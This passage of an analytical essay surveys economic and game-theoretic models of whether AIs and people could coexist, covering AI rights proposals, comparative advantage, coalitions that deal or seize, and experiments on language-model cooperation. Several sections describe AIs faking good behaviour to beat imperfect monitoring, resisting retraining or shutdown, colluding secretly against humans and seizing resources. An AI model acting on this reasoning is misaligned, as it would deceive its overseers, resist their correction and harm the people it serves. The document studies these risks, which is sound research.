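Imperfect information is less damaging in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*. In that model, an AI either helps people, at a cost *c* to its own copying, or looks after itself. People reward AIs with extra copies worth *B* but identify the helpful ones correctly only with probability *s*. Selection favours full alignment when

(2*s* − 1)*B* ≥ *c*.

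If helping reduces an AI's copies by 10% and the reward increases them by 20%, people need to judge correctly whether it helped only 75% of the time. The results differ from Ely and Szentes's because this model treats each act as either helpful or selfish, and assumes people identify selfish acts equally well however little harm they do. In Ely and Szentes's market, a machine can deviate so slightly that it hardly ever gets caught. Rough monitoring may therefore be enough against AIs that steal outright, but not against AIs that tilt thousands of small decisions slightly in their own favour.

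The model's conditions are much stricter if people offer no rewards and only restore helpful AIs after a failure. Suppose failures occur in 2% of generations and helping still costs 10%. People then have to judge correctly more than 85% of the time for any helpfulness to survive, and even with perfect judgement only 20% of the AIs' actions would be helpful. Once AIs can restore themselves about a fifth as well as people can, selection no longer favours any helpfulness.

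Harsher penalties do not necessarily help either, because AIs in this model can fake good behaviour. In one worked example, people misjudge 10% of cases and limit the number of copies of AIs that seem selfish. Genuine compliance wins only if this penalty removes between about 12% and 56% of an AI's copies. Above that range, the risk of mistaken punishment makes honest AIs do worse than those that fake good behaviour. Judging AIs also takes effort, and people who leave it to others may get the same benefits.

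Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, put the bottleneck in people's capacity to check what AI agents do. They define a resource leak

*X* = (1 − *τ*)(1 − *s*)*L*,

where *L* is the amount of work agents do, *s* is now the share of it that people can verify, and *τ* is alignment, from 0 to 1. The leak competes with consumption and investment for the economy's output. Suppose agents do 100 units of work, people can verify 60 of them, and alignment is 0.9. The leak is 4. If the agents' work grows tenfold while people can still verify only 60 units, the leak rises to 94. If checking had kept pace, it would be 40, the same share of the work as before.

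As in Ely and Szentes's end state, measured output can grow rapidly while people's share of it shrinks. But Catalini and colleagues think the leak can stay bounded if society invests enough in verification. They doubt that firms will do this unprompted, because a firm that skips a check keeps the savings and passes much of the risk to others. Having AIs check other AIs may save money, but systems with the same architecture tend to miss the same errors. Catalini and colleagues assume the size of the leak from unverified work, though, rather than deriving it from a process by which bad machines spread.

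Two other models suggest that people could protect themselves by refusing to trade. *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (2026) finds that if some agents are much more powerful than the rest, the weaker agents buy nothing from them in any equilibrium. People would then gain nothing from the most capable AIs. *Adopting AI Technologies without Traps* (2026) gives an example with two people, one AI and a single unit of wealth. The AI spends only on itself, so whoever buys from it gets a better service once, but the money never returns to either person. The two people do better if they keep buying from each other.

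That solution depends on the buyer's money coming back. Suppose a purchase from the AI is worth 10 and one from the other person is worth 8. Someone who buys from the AI gets 10, while someone who buys from the other person can spend the same money again when it returns, and gets 16 from two purchases. In an economy of millions, someone who pays a neighbour instead of an AI can expect almost none of that money to return. Each buyer then gains by choosing the AI, even if they would all be better off buying from each other.

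## Whether self-interest would lead AIs to deal fairly with people

Refusing to trade with AIs would protect people only if the AIs then left them alone. Some writers argue that AIs would, because even an unaligned AI would usually gain more by trading with people or ignoring them than by attacking them. If so, people could live fairly safely among AIs that don't care about them.

### The argument from nature

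Species that threaten each other often settle into arrangements that let both survive. Optimists about AI sort these into mutualism, in which both sides benefit; avoidance, in which fighting does more harm than keeping away; and indifference, in which one side hardly notices the other.

Gelada monkeys in Ethiopia let wolves wander close to their young, which would be easy prey. Zoologists think the wolves keep other predators away and catch rodents more easily among the monkeys, so they have learned to leave the young alone. Two sides can coexist this way without being nearly equal in strength. People could wipe out bees, which sting, but protect them because they pollinate crops. Swimmers avoid jellyfish instead of trying to exterminate them, and most people never think about plankton.

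An AI might find people useful, look for its own source of energy instead of fighting over theirs, or devote itself to some game they never hear about. Mutualism between AIs and people could resemble farming, with people as the livestock.

However, a survey of living species leaves out those that were driven to extinction. It also includes many pairs of species that never competed for the same resources. People had nothing against most of the rainforest species they destroyed, but they wanted the land. If AIs come to want land and energy on a large scale, the fate of those species may be a better guide to our prospects than the survival of plankton.

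Greater ability can tilt an AI's choice toward eliminating people, because eliminating them becomes easier while what the AI would gain stays the same. Optimists reply that the choice should not tilt, since greater ability also makes it easier to avoid people. But suppose people occupy land worth 50 units of resources to an AI, eliminating them would take 100 units, and working around them would take 20. The AI would lose 50 units by eliminating them and only 20 by working around them. If both options then took nine-tenths less, it would gain 40 units by eliminating them and still lose 2 by working around them.

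### A prisoner's dilemma between people and AIs

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein expect conflict between AIs and people under present law, which treats an AI as its developer's property. They reason that a company whose AI shares 40% of its aims would rather have one that shares 80%, so it has good reason to retrain or replace the AI it has. An AI that foresees this has reason to resist, and its resistance gives people more reason to act quickly.

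They model this as a game in which each side can either attack or ignore the other. Attacking means trying to disempower the other side permanently, which for people includes shutting the AI down or retraining it. Ignoring means pursuing one's own aims.

| | AI attacks | AI ignores |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| **People ignore** | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

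This is the prisoner's dilemma with larger payoffs, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each when they could have had 3,000 each. The game applies only to moderately powerful AIs, because a weak AI could not win a conflict and an overwhelmingly strong AI would have nothing to fear from one.

Threatening AIs with legal penalties would not change much, because an AI that already expects shutdown has little left to lose. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a right not to be shut down would be enough. Such a right benefits the AI only at people's expense, and people who expected AIs to grow stronger would be tempted to violate it while they could still win.

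### How contracts would change the payoffs

People and AIs could not rely on a peace treaty, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. Salib and Goldstein propose many small contracts instead. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked. For this to work, AIs would need the rights to make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them, all of which corporations already have.

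Courts can enforce bargains of this size. Without a court, a single sale is the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, in which cheating an honest partner yields 5 and an honest exchange yields 3. A court that makes cheats pay compensation reduces the payoff from cheating to 2, so both sides prefer to trade honestly.

An attack worth 5,000 happens only once, but exchanges worth 3 each can continue, and after 1,667 of them each side has earned more than 5,000. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which means valuing later gains less than earlier ones, and say that including it would generally just require more exchanges. But if discounting is steep enough, no number of exchanges is worth 5,000. If each exchange is worth *d* times as much as the one before it, the total is 3/(1 − *d*), as in the earlier repeated game, and it exceeds 5,000 only if *d* is above 0.9994. With one exchange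 a day, an AI could discount the future by up to about 20% a year and still prefer trade. With one a month, the limit would be less than 1% a year. If a thousand contracts ran at once, though, each round would be worth 3,000, and *d* would only have to exceed 0.4. The proposal therefore needs a large volume of trade relative to what an attacker could seize.

It also needs trust. Even in the repeated game, a side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by waiting. Suppose lasting trade is worth 6,000 to an AI, and let *q* be the chance that people will leave it alone. Trading is better when

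6,000*q* > 5,000*q* + 1,000(1 − *q*),

which means that *q* must be above 1/2. If lasting trade is worth 10,000, *q* needs to be only above 1/6. Salib and Goldstein think that granting the rights would itself build trust, because it would show that people meant to cooperate.

The evidence offered for the model comes from people. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In a randomised trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. This is decent evidence that trade can reduce hostility, but none of these groups could copy itself or learn to do all of the other's work.

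In this account, peace would depend on lawmakers granting AIs some rights and withholding others, so it would not arise by default. Salib and Goldstein would give AIs no right to reproduce, improve themselves or keep their affairs fully private, since any of these could help an AI grow strong enough to stop needing people.

### Whether most AIs would gain by obeying the law

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, supports the proposal in *Consider granting AIs freedom*. His example is an AI of roughly human ability that wants as many paperclips as possible. If it stole, it would risk being deactivated, which would be disastrous for its goal. If it could own property, it could work and buy paperclips openly. Barnett thinks the vast majority of unaligned agents would be in a similar position. The exceptions would be agents with intrinsically destructive aims, such as one that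 valued stealing for its own sake.

One commenter compares this to preventing burglary by handing burglars the money. Owning property will get an AI more paperclips, but owning property and getting away with crime will get it more still. Suppose a crime would double the AI's wealth, but there is a 40% chance that the police will catch it and it will lose everything. On average it would end up with 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 times its current wealth, so it would gain from the crime. The law would deter it only if the chance of being caught were above 50%.

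Barnett replies that people also want different things, and mostly live in peace because their institutions make it worthwhile. That seems right for AIs that people can catch and punish. But most people would not commit a terrible crime even if they were sure to get away with it, and an AI without that scruple would have to be watched much more closely. The claim that most agents would gain by obeying the law therefore depends partly on how well the law will be enforced.

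In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi (2026) argues that AIs with property of their own would have a reason to respect people's property. The other 49 American states could seize Alaska's wealth, about $1 trillion excluding federal property, and Alaska could not stop them. Assadi thinks they refrain mainly because no one's property would feel safe afterwards, and investment would collapse. AIs that owned property would have the same worry about robbing people, even if the police could not stop them and people did no useful work and lived entirely on their investments.

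Assadi recognises that this would fail if a single AI became dominant, if AIs coordinated so well that they no longer needed property law, or if they agreed to protect only one another's property. He expects many kinds of AI to enter the economy gradually, which would make all three outcomes less likely. He puts the chance of a runaway improvement in AI software at 5% to 10%.

An agreement to protect only AIs is hard to rule out. Assadi thinks the American government made a serious mistake when it removed the Cherokees from their land, because other tribes became less willing to negotiate. Yet white Americans went on trusting their own titles to land. A society can apparently rob one group without alarming everyone else if it is obvious who belongs to the group, and the distinction between people and software is about as obvious as any.

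Supporters of AI rights also disagree about how much control people should keep. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes that AIs own their weights and the computing power they need, and that nobody be able to take these away. AIs would have a reason to keep to this arrangement because it would protect them from one another as well as from people. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) contends that courts already balance rights against each other, so AIs could have rights and people could still shut down a dangerous one after due process. The off-switch would reassure people, but if they could use it whenever they found a better model, AIs would face the original dilemma again.

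### Why a worse worker can still find work

Trade keeps the peace between AIs and people only while people have something to sell. They may have more to sell than it seems because of comparative advantage, the principle that a job should go to whoever gives up less to do it. In an example from Salib and Goldstein, Alice is a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, takes an hour and charges $300. Alice is faster, but she hires Betty because doing the taxes herself would cost her $500 in lost earnings.

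The same reasoning applies to a person who is worse than an AI at everything. The following example uses invented numbers and an AI running on one server.

| | Problems solved in an hour | Repairs made in an hour | What one repair costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 | 10 | 10 problems |
| Person | 1 | 2 | Half a problem |

The person and the AI both gain if the AI solves more than half a problem but fewer than ten for each repair the person makes. At five problems per repair, the person makes two repairs in an hour and gets ten problems solved, instead of the one they could have solved alone. The AI solves ten problems for the person but saves enough time on repairs to solve twenty.

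An AI can copy itself, so it is not short of time as Alice is. But every copy needs a chip and electricity, and while these are scarce, each repair uses computing that the AI could have put to better use. The economist Noah Smith uses this argument in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* to explain why people might keep well-paid work even if machines could do all of it better. Salib and Goldstein add that the better an AI becomes at what it values most, the more it gives up by doing anything else.

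### When people cost more than they produce

Comparative advantage shows that both sides gain from trade, but not that the person earns enough to live on. In the example, the person's two repairs save the AI 12 minutes of computing every hour. Suppose the land and energy that keep the person alive for an hour could instead run a server for 18 minutes. Both are still better off trading than not trading, but the AI would gain more by taking the land and energy and making the repairs itself.

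Progress in AI could make this worse. If the AI became twice as fast at repairs, the person's work would save it only 6 minutes. If it instead became ten times better at solving problems, both the 12 minutes and the 18 minutes would be worth ten times as much.

Horses could still pull carts after the car arrived, but often not profitably enough to pay for their hay. There are now far fewer of them, and people keep them mostly for entertainment. *On comparative advantage and AGI* draws the general lesson that no economic law guarantees a job for everyone who wants one, or a wage above any particular level.

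In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), Barnett guesses a 1 in 3 chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. He does not conclude that people would starve, because they could live on dividends, welfare or charity. But their survival would then depend on AIs and governments respecting their claims to this income without needing their labour.

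How an AI would treat people depends largely on which resource is scarce. Salib and Goldstein concede that an AI short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people "starve in the dark". An AI short of chips might hire people instead, because they don't need chips, and spare electricity is useless without a server to run. In the example, the 18 minutes would become zero, so the AI would gain by feeding a person who saved it 12 minutes.

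They suggest that a very capable AI might solve its energy problem, perhaps with fusion, and then be limited by chips instead. But making chips also takes energy, land and materials, and an AI with spare energy would have strong reason to build more chips until energy was scarce again. A commenter on *AI rights for human safety* similarly calls such limits a poor basis for long-term hopes, since more efficient computing would reduce the energy needed to outperform a human brain.

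Jobs that only people did would also attract automation. If computing power kept growing while one essential job still needed people, that job would hold back everything else. The price of that work would rise until it was worth automating, assuming machines could do it. People might keep work that customers wanted a person to do, or work that mattered little to the rest of the economy, but neither seems to give them a strong bargaining position.

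### The price of sunlight

Perhaps AIs would leave Earth alone simply because the solar system is so large. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky attacks this idea in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. He imagines AIs far more capable than people surrounding the Sun with a shell that captures its light. Earth has a radius *r* of about 6.4 million metres and is at a distance *D* of about 150 billion metres, so the share of sunlight that it receives is

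*r*²/(4*D*²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

To leave a gap in the shell for Earth, the AIs would have to give up that share of their income. The same share of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77, and he does not give people $77 just because he can afford to.

People also couldn't count on buying the light. Arnault would pay $77 for a biscuit only if he wanted it that badly and nobody else was offering him one for less. Similarly, an AI would sell people $77 worth of sunlight only if they could use it to make something the AI valued more than what it could make with the same light. Yudkowsky thinks it would be rather odd if they could. He also doesn't expect every AI to have modest wants, because companies will keep building more ambitious systems as long as these earn more.

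He seems correct on the narrow point that the Sun's size alone gives an AI no reason to spare people. An AI that did care about people would not need a large solar system to support them. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 billion watts, a tiny fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth, would be enough for everyone.

One reply is that sparing people would take so little of an AI's resources that it would need hardly any reason to do so. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has argued that AIs might care about people a little. Commenters on Yudkowsky's essay point out that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity, roughly 0.06% of his fortune and more than a million times the share that Earth would need. Defenders of Yudkowsky answer that Arnault picks his own causes, and that an AI would have countless other uses for small shares of its resources. An AI might also care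 in a distorted way, and keep people alive in conditions they would hate. Christiano's reply is still serious, but it relies on AIs being slightly aligned, not on their self-interest.

Another commenter does appeal to self-interest. An AI might one day meet other superintelligences, perhaps from elsewhere in the galaxy, and want them to trust it. Sparing its makers would take few resources and would show that it doesn't betray those who helped it. But the others might regard people as too weak to count as partners, in which case killing them would reveal little about how the AI treats its equals. The argument gives people some hope, though how much is hard to quantify.

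Sparing people would take a small share of an AI's resources only if the AI already controlled the Sun's output. An AI still confined to Earth would get nearly all its land, energy and materials from the planet, and people would be using much of them. It would therefore have to give up the largest share of its resources to spare people when it first became able to choose whether to do so.

### How long AIs will need people

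At present, AIs depend on people for almost everything physical. Salib and Goldstein point out that people own the computers. People also make the chips, run the power stations and replace failed parts. An AI that got rid of people now would have to survive on the hardware already running. If a tenth of that hardware failed each year, less than half would still work after seven years.

This dependence could change the payoffs in the original game even if AIs gained no new rights. Suppose it lowered an AI's payoff for a successful attack from 5,000 to 3,000 and raised its payoff for peace to 4,000. If people also gained more from peace than from attacking, peace would be stable even in a single round, as long as each side trusted the other. If the dependence were weaker, so that the AI's payoff was 4,000 for a successful attack and 3,500 for peace, the AI would still attack.

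An AI that needs people's work does not have to treat them fairly. It could deceive or threaten the technicians it relied on, or cooperate until it had robots to replace them. Salib and Goldstein accept that in the worst case, AI rights would only delay a conflict.

Robots will probably take longer to replace people than software will. Assadi noted in January 2026 that the smartest AIs lacked robot hands and could not change a light bulb. Salib and Goldstein think people are far better at handling awkward objects such as laundry, although the demonstrations they cite date from 2022 and 2024. They don't expect this advantage to last very long, because companies are investing heavily in self-driving cars, drones and robots. People may keep delicate work longest, because robots have a poorer sense of touch and training data for some tasks is hard to get.

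Chips are still scarce compared with workers. Epoch AI expects chips to support 33 to 171 million frontier agents by 2027, while the world has roughly 3.5 billion workers. But agents could outnumber workers within about two to three years after 2027 if capacity to run them kept growing 4.6-fold a year, the rate Li found, or within about three to five years if it grew only as fast as raw computing power. Both forecasts assume that chip factories and power supplies can keep up, which they may not.

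Billions of AI agents without bodies would need people to build and repair things until robots could do that work, including making chips and more robots. Salib and Goldstein suggest that the law could prolong this dependence by forbidding AIs to improve at certain tasks that people do better. Companies would then have to keep paying people for work that machines could learn to do more cheaply, while competitors in countries without such a law could use the machines.

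## Why cooperation among AIs need not include people

A law that reserved some jobs for people would only postpone the day when AIs could manage without them. AIs might still cooperate very well with one another after that, but their cooperation would not necessarily protect people. Hendrycks argued that most of the mechanisms that produce cooperation in nature could work among AIs and leave people out. Kin selection favours relatives, and reciprocity favours partners who have something to offer, can punish a cheat and will be around later.

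People may eventually meet none of these conditions. They can't even count on future meetings, because a side strong enough to end the relationship decides how long it lasts.

We can't infer how AIs will treat people from how well they treat each other, but that doesn't mean they would attack people.

### Where cooperation stops

A reader replying to Vendrov could not think of any system of cooperators that had formed without a boundary. Complex cells, tribes and insect colonies all set themselves apart from predators and rival groups, and faced such fierce rivalry that their members had to act almost as one body to survive. Vendrov answered that symbiosis, in which different species live closely together, is common in nature. Cooperation can therefore cross a boundary, but it usually lasts where each side supplies something the other lacks, and people may have nothing left to offer AIs.

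Groups that cooperate internally and exploit outsiders could survive for a long time and do catastrophic damage, and people could easily be among the outsiders. This could happen even if, as another reader expects, forgiving cooperators eventually win nearly everywhere because cooperation is more efficient.

Humans cooperate with one another on an enormous scale but leave farm animals outside that cooperation. The law protects these animals largely as property, which keeps them numerous but doesn't ensure that they are treated well. Better treatment has come mostly from people who care about animals.

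Language models also distinguish between insiders and outsiders in experiments. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) divided 64 AI agents into two arbitrary groups. Each agent chose among 13 ways of splitting points between two others, where more for one meant less for the other. Agents tended to favour their own group, but the favouritism disappeared when the experimenters told them that the other group consisted of people. Wang and colleagues think the models absorbed both the bias and a norm of fairness towards people, and that the norm works only while an agent recognises that it is dealing with a person. If so, training protected people in this experiment, since the agents had nothing to gain by being fair to them.

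A different test suggests the boundary may separate people from AIs in general. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *AI-AI Bias*, asked models to choose between products based on two descriptions, one written by a person and one by a model. GPT-4 chose the product with GPT-4's description 88% of the time, while human assistants preferred GPT-4's description only 28% of the time. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, re-analysed 21,828 choices by five models from a later version of the study and found no clear sign that models prefer their own text to other models' text. The average advantage for a model's own text was about 2 percentage points, which could be chance. The data were probably sufficient to detect an advantage of 3.4 points or more.

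These models all shared the same preference, whereas we would expect kin selection to produce favouritism within each family of models. The models are old now, though, and a preference for a writing style is much weaker than an alliance. A person can also get the benefit by having a model write the description, although Laurito and colleagues warn that the price of access could then become a tax on taking part in the market.

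### When a coalition would deal and when it would seize

An invented example shows how people's safety could depend on their usefulness and strength. Suppose a coalition of AIs gains *g* from trading with people in each period, and values each period's gain at *d* times the one before. People hold resources worth *W* to the coalition. Taking them would cost *K*, which includes damage, the risk of failure and the distrust of other AIs. The coalition does better by dealing with people as long as

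*g*/(1 − *d*) > *W* − *K*.

| | Value of dealing | Value of seizing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| *g* = 2, *d* = 0.9, *W* = 50, *K* = 35 | 20 | 15 | Deal |
| Seizing gets cheaper: *K* = 10 | 20 | 40 | Seize |
| Trade is worth half as much: *g* = 1, *K* = 35 | 10 | 15 | Seize |

With *g* at 2, the coalition switches to seizing when *K* falls below 30. Better cooperation among AIs can lower *K* past that point, because AIs that trust each other can prepare in secret and don't have to guard against one another during the fight. People might also rely on some of the same AIs for their defence. If those AIs account for 25 of the original 35, *K* drops to 10 when they change sides.

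Patience may not help people either. It may make long-lived AIs more reluctant to spoil a relationship, but it also makes seizing land and power stations more attractive, because these produce income for years. Raising *d* from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the value of dealing to 40. If *W* is 50 because people's resources would bring the coalition 5 in every period, the same rise in *d* doubles *W* to 100. Even when *K* is 35, seizing the resources is then worth 65, more than dealing. A patient coalition prefers to deal only if trade brings in nearly as much as ownership would, or if seizing is very costly.

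The coalition could also trade at first and seize later. Suppose *K* is 35 today and the coalition expects it to fall to 10 after five periods. Trading until then and seizing afterwards is worth about 32, compared with 20 for trading forever and 15 for seizing at once. People could therefore infer little from a long record of fair dealing about what the coalition would do once it grew stronger.

### Whether rival AIs would unite against people

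AIs with unwanted aims probably wouldn't all want the same thing, so people might try to play them off against each other, for example by having them supervise one another and rewarding any that reported a plot. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that AIs with conflicting aims would still have reason to join forces, because they can divide the resources people hold without agreeing on what to do with them.

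In the example, two AIs that seized everything at a joint cost of 10 would gain 20 each. To keep one of them loyal, people would have to make loyalty worth more than 20 to it, out of the 50 they held. People would be in a better position against twenty AIs, because each AI would gain only 2. If the plot needed all twenty, people could stop it by winning over just one. But if any fifteen were enough, people would have to win over six, and each would demand more because a smaller group of plotters could split the proceeds.

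*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* describes a deal of this kind. An AI that people have withdrawn from service could review its past work and reveal where its copies had secretly colluded, in return for resources later. Such an AI has few other ways to get what it wants, so a modest offer might be enough. But a deal requires several conditions to hold at once, including gains for both sides and credible promises. If three independent conditions each held in 70% of cases, all three would hold in about a third.

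One critic of the alliance argument expects partly aligned AIs to rally around people, because they share some concern for them. AIs with unrelated aims would have no such natural basis for uniting. This seems plausible if people can still tell which faction is on their side when both are much smarter than they are. It also assumes that some of the AIs already care about people, and self-interest alone doesn't make them care.

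### What alignment adds, and how much is enough

An aligned coalition has a reason to cooperate that remains when *K* falls. Let *A* be the value it places on people keeping what they have. It then deals when

*g*/(1 − *d*) + *A* > *W* − *K*.

With *K* at 10, people are safe if *A* is above 20. If they also had nothing to sell and could not resist, *A* would have to be above 50, so the coalition would have to value people's ownership more than its own use of the same resources.

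Much less care would be enough to keep people alive. Suppose people could live comfortably on resources worth 1 of the 50. An AI that valued their survival at slightly more than 1 would leave them that much and might take the other 49. How much alignment is enough therefore depends on what we want people to keep. Slight care might secure their survival, but AIs would need to care a great deal for people to keep their present share of the world.

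*AI Co-operation and AI Alignment*, a 2026 post prompted by that year's attack on the company Hugging Face, suggests that reciprocity might be easier to achieve than alignment. Under its proposal, AIs would have reason to cooperate while people could still threaten them, and would afterwards be at least partly motivated to keep people around. The post notes that Liechtenstein and Nauru survive even though nuclear powers could destroy them. But other governments would object to such an attack, which helps deter it, and many of the attacker's own citizens would be appalled. AIs might face neither restraint. A motive to keep people around once they can no longer retaliate is also a weak form of alignment rather than reciprocity.

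Millidge advises aligning as much of the AI population as possible because AIs could form coalitions. He thinks someone will probably build a few AIs with terrible aims, by accident or for fun, but the others would have strong reasons to unite and stop them. He doesn't think these others need identical values, because people have different values too and mostly get along. It may be enough for their values to overlap in a way that is decent for people. He also hopes brain implants will let people communicate with AIs directly and take part in AI society.

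In the example, aligned AIs protect people from unaligned ones by raising *K*. Suppose *K* is 10 when no AI defends people, and rises by 5 for each additional 10% of the world's AI power on people's side. *K* then passes 30 once aligned AIs hold more than 40% of the power. They would not need a majority of that power, but a million small assistants might have less of it than one large cluster.

If a few families of models dominate, whether most AI systems are aligned depends on how those few families turn out. If each family has a 70% chance of being aligned, people are safe 70% of the time with a single family. With ten equally powerful families whose chances are independent, at least five are aligned about 95% of the time. Real families would be far from independent because developers use similar data and training methods, so the benefit of having more families is probably much smaller.

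### Whether selection wears away care for people

Even if developers instil some care for people, competition might remove it. One counterargument is that power serves almost any aim, so an AI that cares about people a little can still do whatever it takes to gain power. It would be as competitive as an AI that wanted only power, so competition would not remove its care.

This is nearly right as long as caring for people takes few resources. If an AI uses a millionth of its resources on people in each period and its rivals reinvest everything, its size relative to theirs halves only after about 693,000 periods. If it uses a thousandth, its relative size halves after about 693 periods. Supporters of the argument accept that a desperate race could make care take far more resources. If AIs produced so much energy that the oceans began to boil, people would need huge shelters to survive, and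 an AI that gave their welfare only a millionth of the weight in its decisions might not build them. Supporters are fairly optimistic that AIs would coordinate before that point.

A critic replies that selection often eliminates those who plan for long-run power, because they neglect short-run survival. But an AI clever enough to understand this could secure its short-run survival first, and in doing so it might give up care for people before anything else.

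*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* examines cases where helping people takes more of an AI's resources. If an AI's help benefits people in general, and people then support all AIs equally, its rivals gain as much as it does without helping. Helping survives only if people favour the AIs that helped them. If people do this by restoring those AIs first after a failure, helping works as a kind of insurance, because a fault in shared weights can stop a whole family of AIs at once.

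AIs may find a better way to recover from failures than helping people. Under one set of the paper's numbers, each unit of output given up to help people brings nine units of recovery after a failure. If AIs could get more than nine by putting that unit into their own repair systems, selection would eliminate help to people entirely, with no gradual decline as a warning.

Growth can have the same result, because a larger AI population has to share the repair work people can do. In the earlier example from this model, perfect judgement sustained help in 20% of actions. That share would fall to about 18% if AIs could repair themselves just 2% as well as people can, and almost to zero if the number of AIs then grew tenfold.

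AIs that sometimes help people may also do more harm than good overall. If a helpful act does people as much good as a selfish act does harm, AIs that help 18% of the time do more than four times as much harm as good. The human population could then fall once AIs became numerous enough. But in the model, AIs that can't repair themselves at all would never drive people to extinction, because they would dwindle along with the people they depended on.

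In the July 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks what would happen if alignment succeeded. One hope is that agents with good values could copy whatever their rivals do to gain resources, and differ only in how they use those resources. Carlsmith takes this idea, called the strategy-stealing assumption, from Paul Christiano, but doubts that it is always true. Good agents may refuse to lie or exploit others, and they may lose time reflecting. They may also have to protect frail biological humans, which would give their rivals something to attack.

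Carlsmith worries most about a "locust-like" rival that values growth and consumption for their own sake. It might burn a galaxy's resources to reach the next one 1% faster. Two ordinary rivals could bargain to avoid wasting resources in a race, since both would prefer to save them, but the locust-like agent wants to burn them. He concludes that the best futures probably depend on limits to competition, though the control this would require frightens him.

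A commenter on the talk is more optimistic, guessing that defence is about 80% likely to be easier than attack in space. If so, agents with good values could keep what they held, and leaving locusts unchecked would lose about 20% of the future's value on average. Carlsmith concedes that he chose the rival to cause trouble, and that real competition may never produce one. But the vulnerability he describes doesn't depend on locusts. An AI that has to defend cities full of people is at a disadvantage against any rival that doesn't, and this could matter long before anyone reaches another galaxy.

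### Whether a mixed society could stay stable

The most hopeful reply is that people and AIs could form one society whose parts keep each other in check. Audrey Tang, a former digital minister of Taiwan, and Plex, a pseudonymous AI safety researcher, debated this in a published conversation. Tang would begin with communities of people and give each one a "kami", a local AI steward with a limited purpose, budget and scope. In medicine, one kami might simulate proteins and another might share knowledge between laboratories, but none would have the unlimited goal of curing cancer.

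Tang grants that if people and AIs merely live side by side, the result could be a singleton, because agents that always want more tend to beat agents that settle for enough. Tang hopes instead for symbiogenesis, in which a larger organism absorbs a smaller one, as early cells did with the ancestors of mitochondria. Tang later gave wheat as another example of a slower community shaping a faster one, since in a sense the crop domesticated the farmers.

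Plex expects people inside such a union to become irrelevant. Larger agents would not need the people, so those that ignored human input would decide faster and outcompete those that used it. Rules alone would not prevent this. If every powerful AI had to support 100,000 conscious humans, competition would produce whatever arrangement met the rule with the fewest resources. Plex thinks a mixed society could last only if its most powerful members shared firm values that protected people and acted together against any member that violated those values.

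In Tang's examples, the stronger partner still needs the weaker one. A cell keeps its mitochondria because they supply it with energy, and farmers keep wheat because they eat it. These cases show that a weaker partner can last for a very long time while it is needed, but they don't show what happens when the need ends.

Tang also thinks bounded systems could offer better returns, which would lead investors to avoid unbounded ones. There is a precedent in Freon, a gas that damaged the ozone layer, which governments agreed to phase out before the alternatives were viable on a large scale. Plex answers that unbounded AI would earn much more, and that no one has ever held back a technology of such economic and military importance. Detecting how far a company has moved towards an unbounded system also costs more than hiding it.

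The underlying dispute is about whether small departures add up. In Plex's view, any part of a system that nobody has constrained drifts towards seeking power, so weaker AIs would slow the drift but not stop it. That is a strong claim, and neither Plex nor Tang has a formal model of it. Tang's proposal needs a way to punish defectors, and Tang accepts that a community that looks after its own affairs can lose to one that prepares for war. Someone would have to organise that defence, so even in Tang's more hopeful account, cooperation does not emerge by default.

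One reader of the exchange proposes a contract under which groups of people and AIs that think well together would share their combined intelligence only with AIs that follow the rules. This would raise *g* in the deal-or-seize example, and it might work well as long as the group knew things that outside AIs could not easily discover.

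## What experiments with language-model agents show

A contract like that would work only if AIs changed their behaviour when the rewards changed. Researchers have tested this by giving language models standard social dilemmas. Some have also let the more successful players multiply, which directly tests the claim that cooperation emerges by default. Nearly all the players are AIs, so most of the results concern how AI systems treat one another, not how they would treat people.

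### Single rounds and free-riding

In *CoopEval* (2026), Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues had six language models play four social dilemmas against one another, with every possible match-up played three times. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, with and without step-by-step reasoning. They made more than 50,000 decisions in total. In single-round games, the recent models almost always defected. Only GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time, and it still refused to contribute in about 80% of its public goods games.

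In a public goods game, each player can keep a unit or put it into a common pot, which the experimenters multiply and divide equally among all players. With three players and a multiplier of 1.5, each unit in the pot returns 0.5 to each player, so the contributor loses 0.5 while the group gains 0.5. If all three contribute, they get 1.5 each, and if none does, they get 1 each.

The prompts instructed every model to maximise its own points, and defecting does that in a single round, so the result doesn't show that the models prefer to defect. But little held them back from defecting, since their explanations never mentioned trust or the common good, except in a few answers from the reasoning version of Gemini.

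Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* cites two earlier studies, both from 2025, that attributed lower cooperation to reasoning. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that reasoning models became free-riders in repeated public goods games, and Li and Shirado found that models optimised for stronger reasoning cooperated less in social dilemmas. These findings fit Millidge's worry that a capable AI would calculate when to cooperate instead of following a rule. Repetition also encourages cooperation less in a public goods game than in a two-player game, because a contributor who punishes a free-rider by withholding contributions also hurts everyone else.

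But reasoning can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-30B and the non-reasoning version of Gemini also defected. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that developers now train even these models on text from reasoning models.

### Which arrangements restored cooperation

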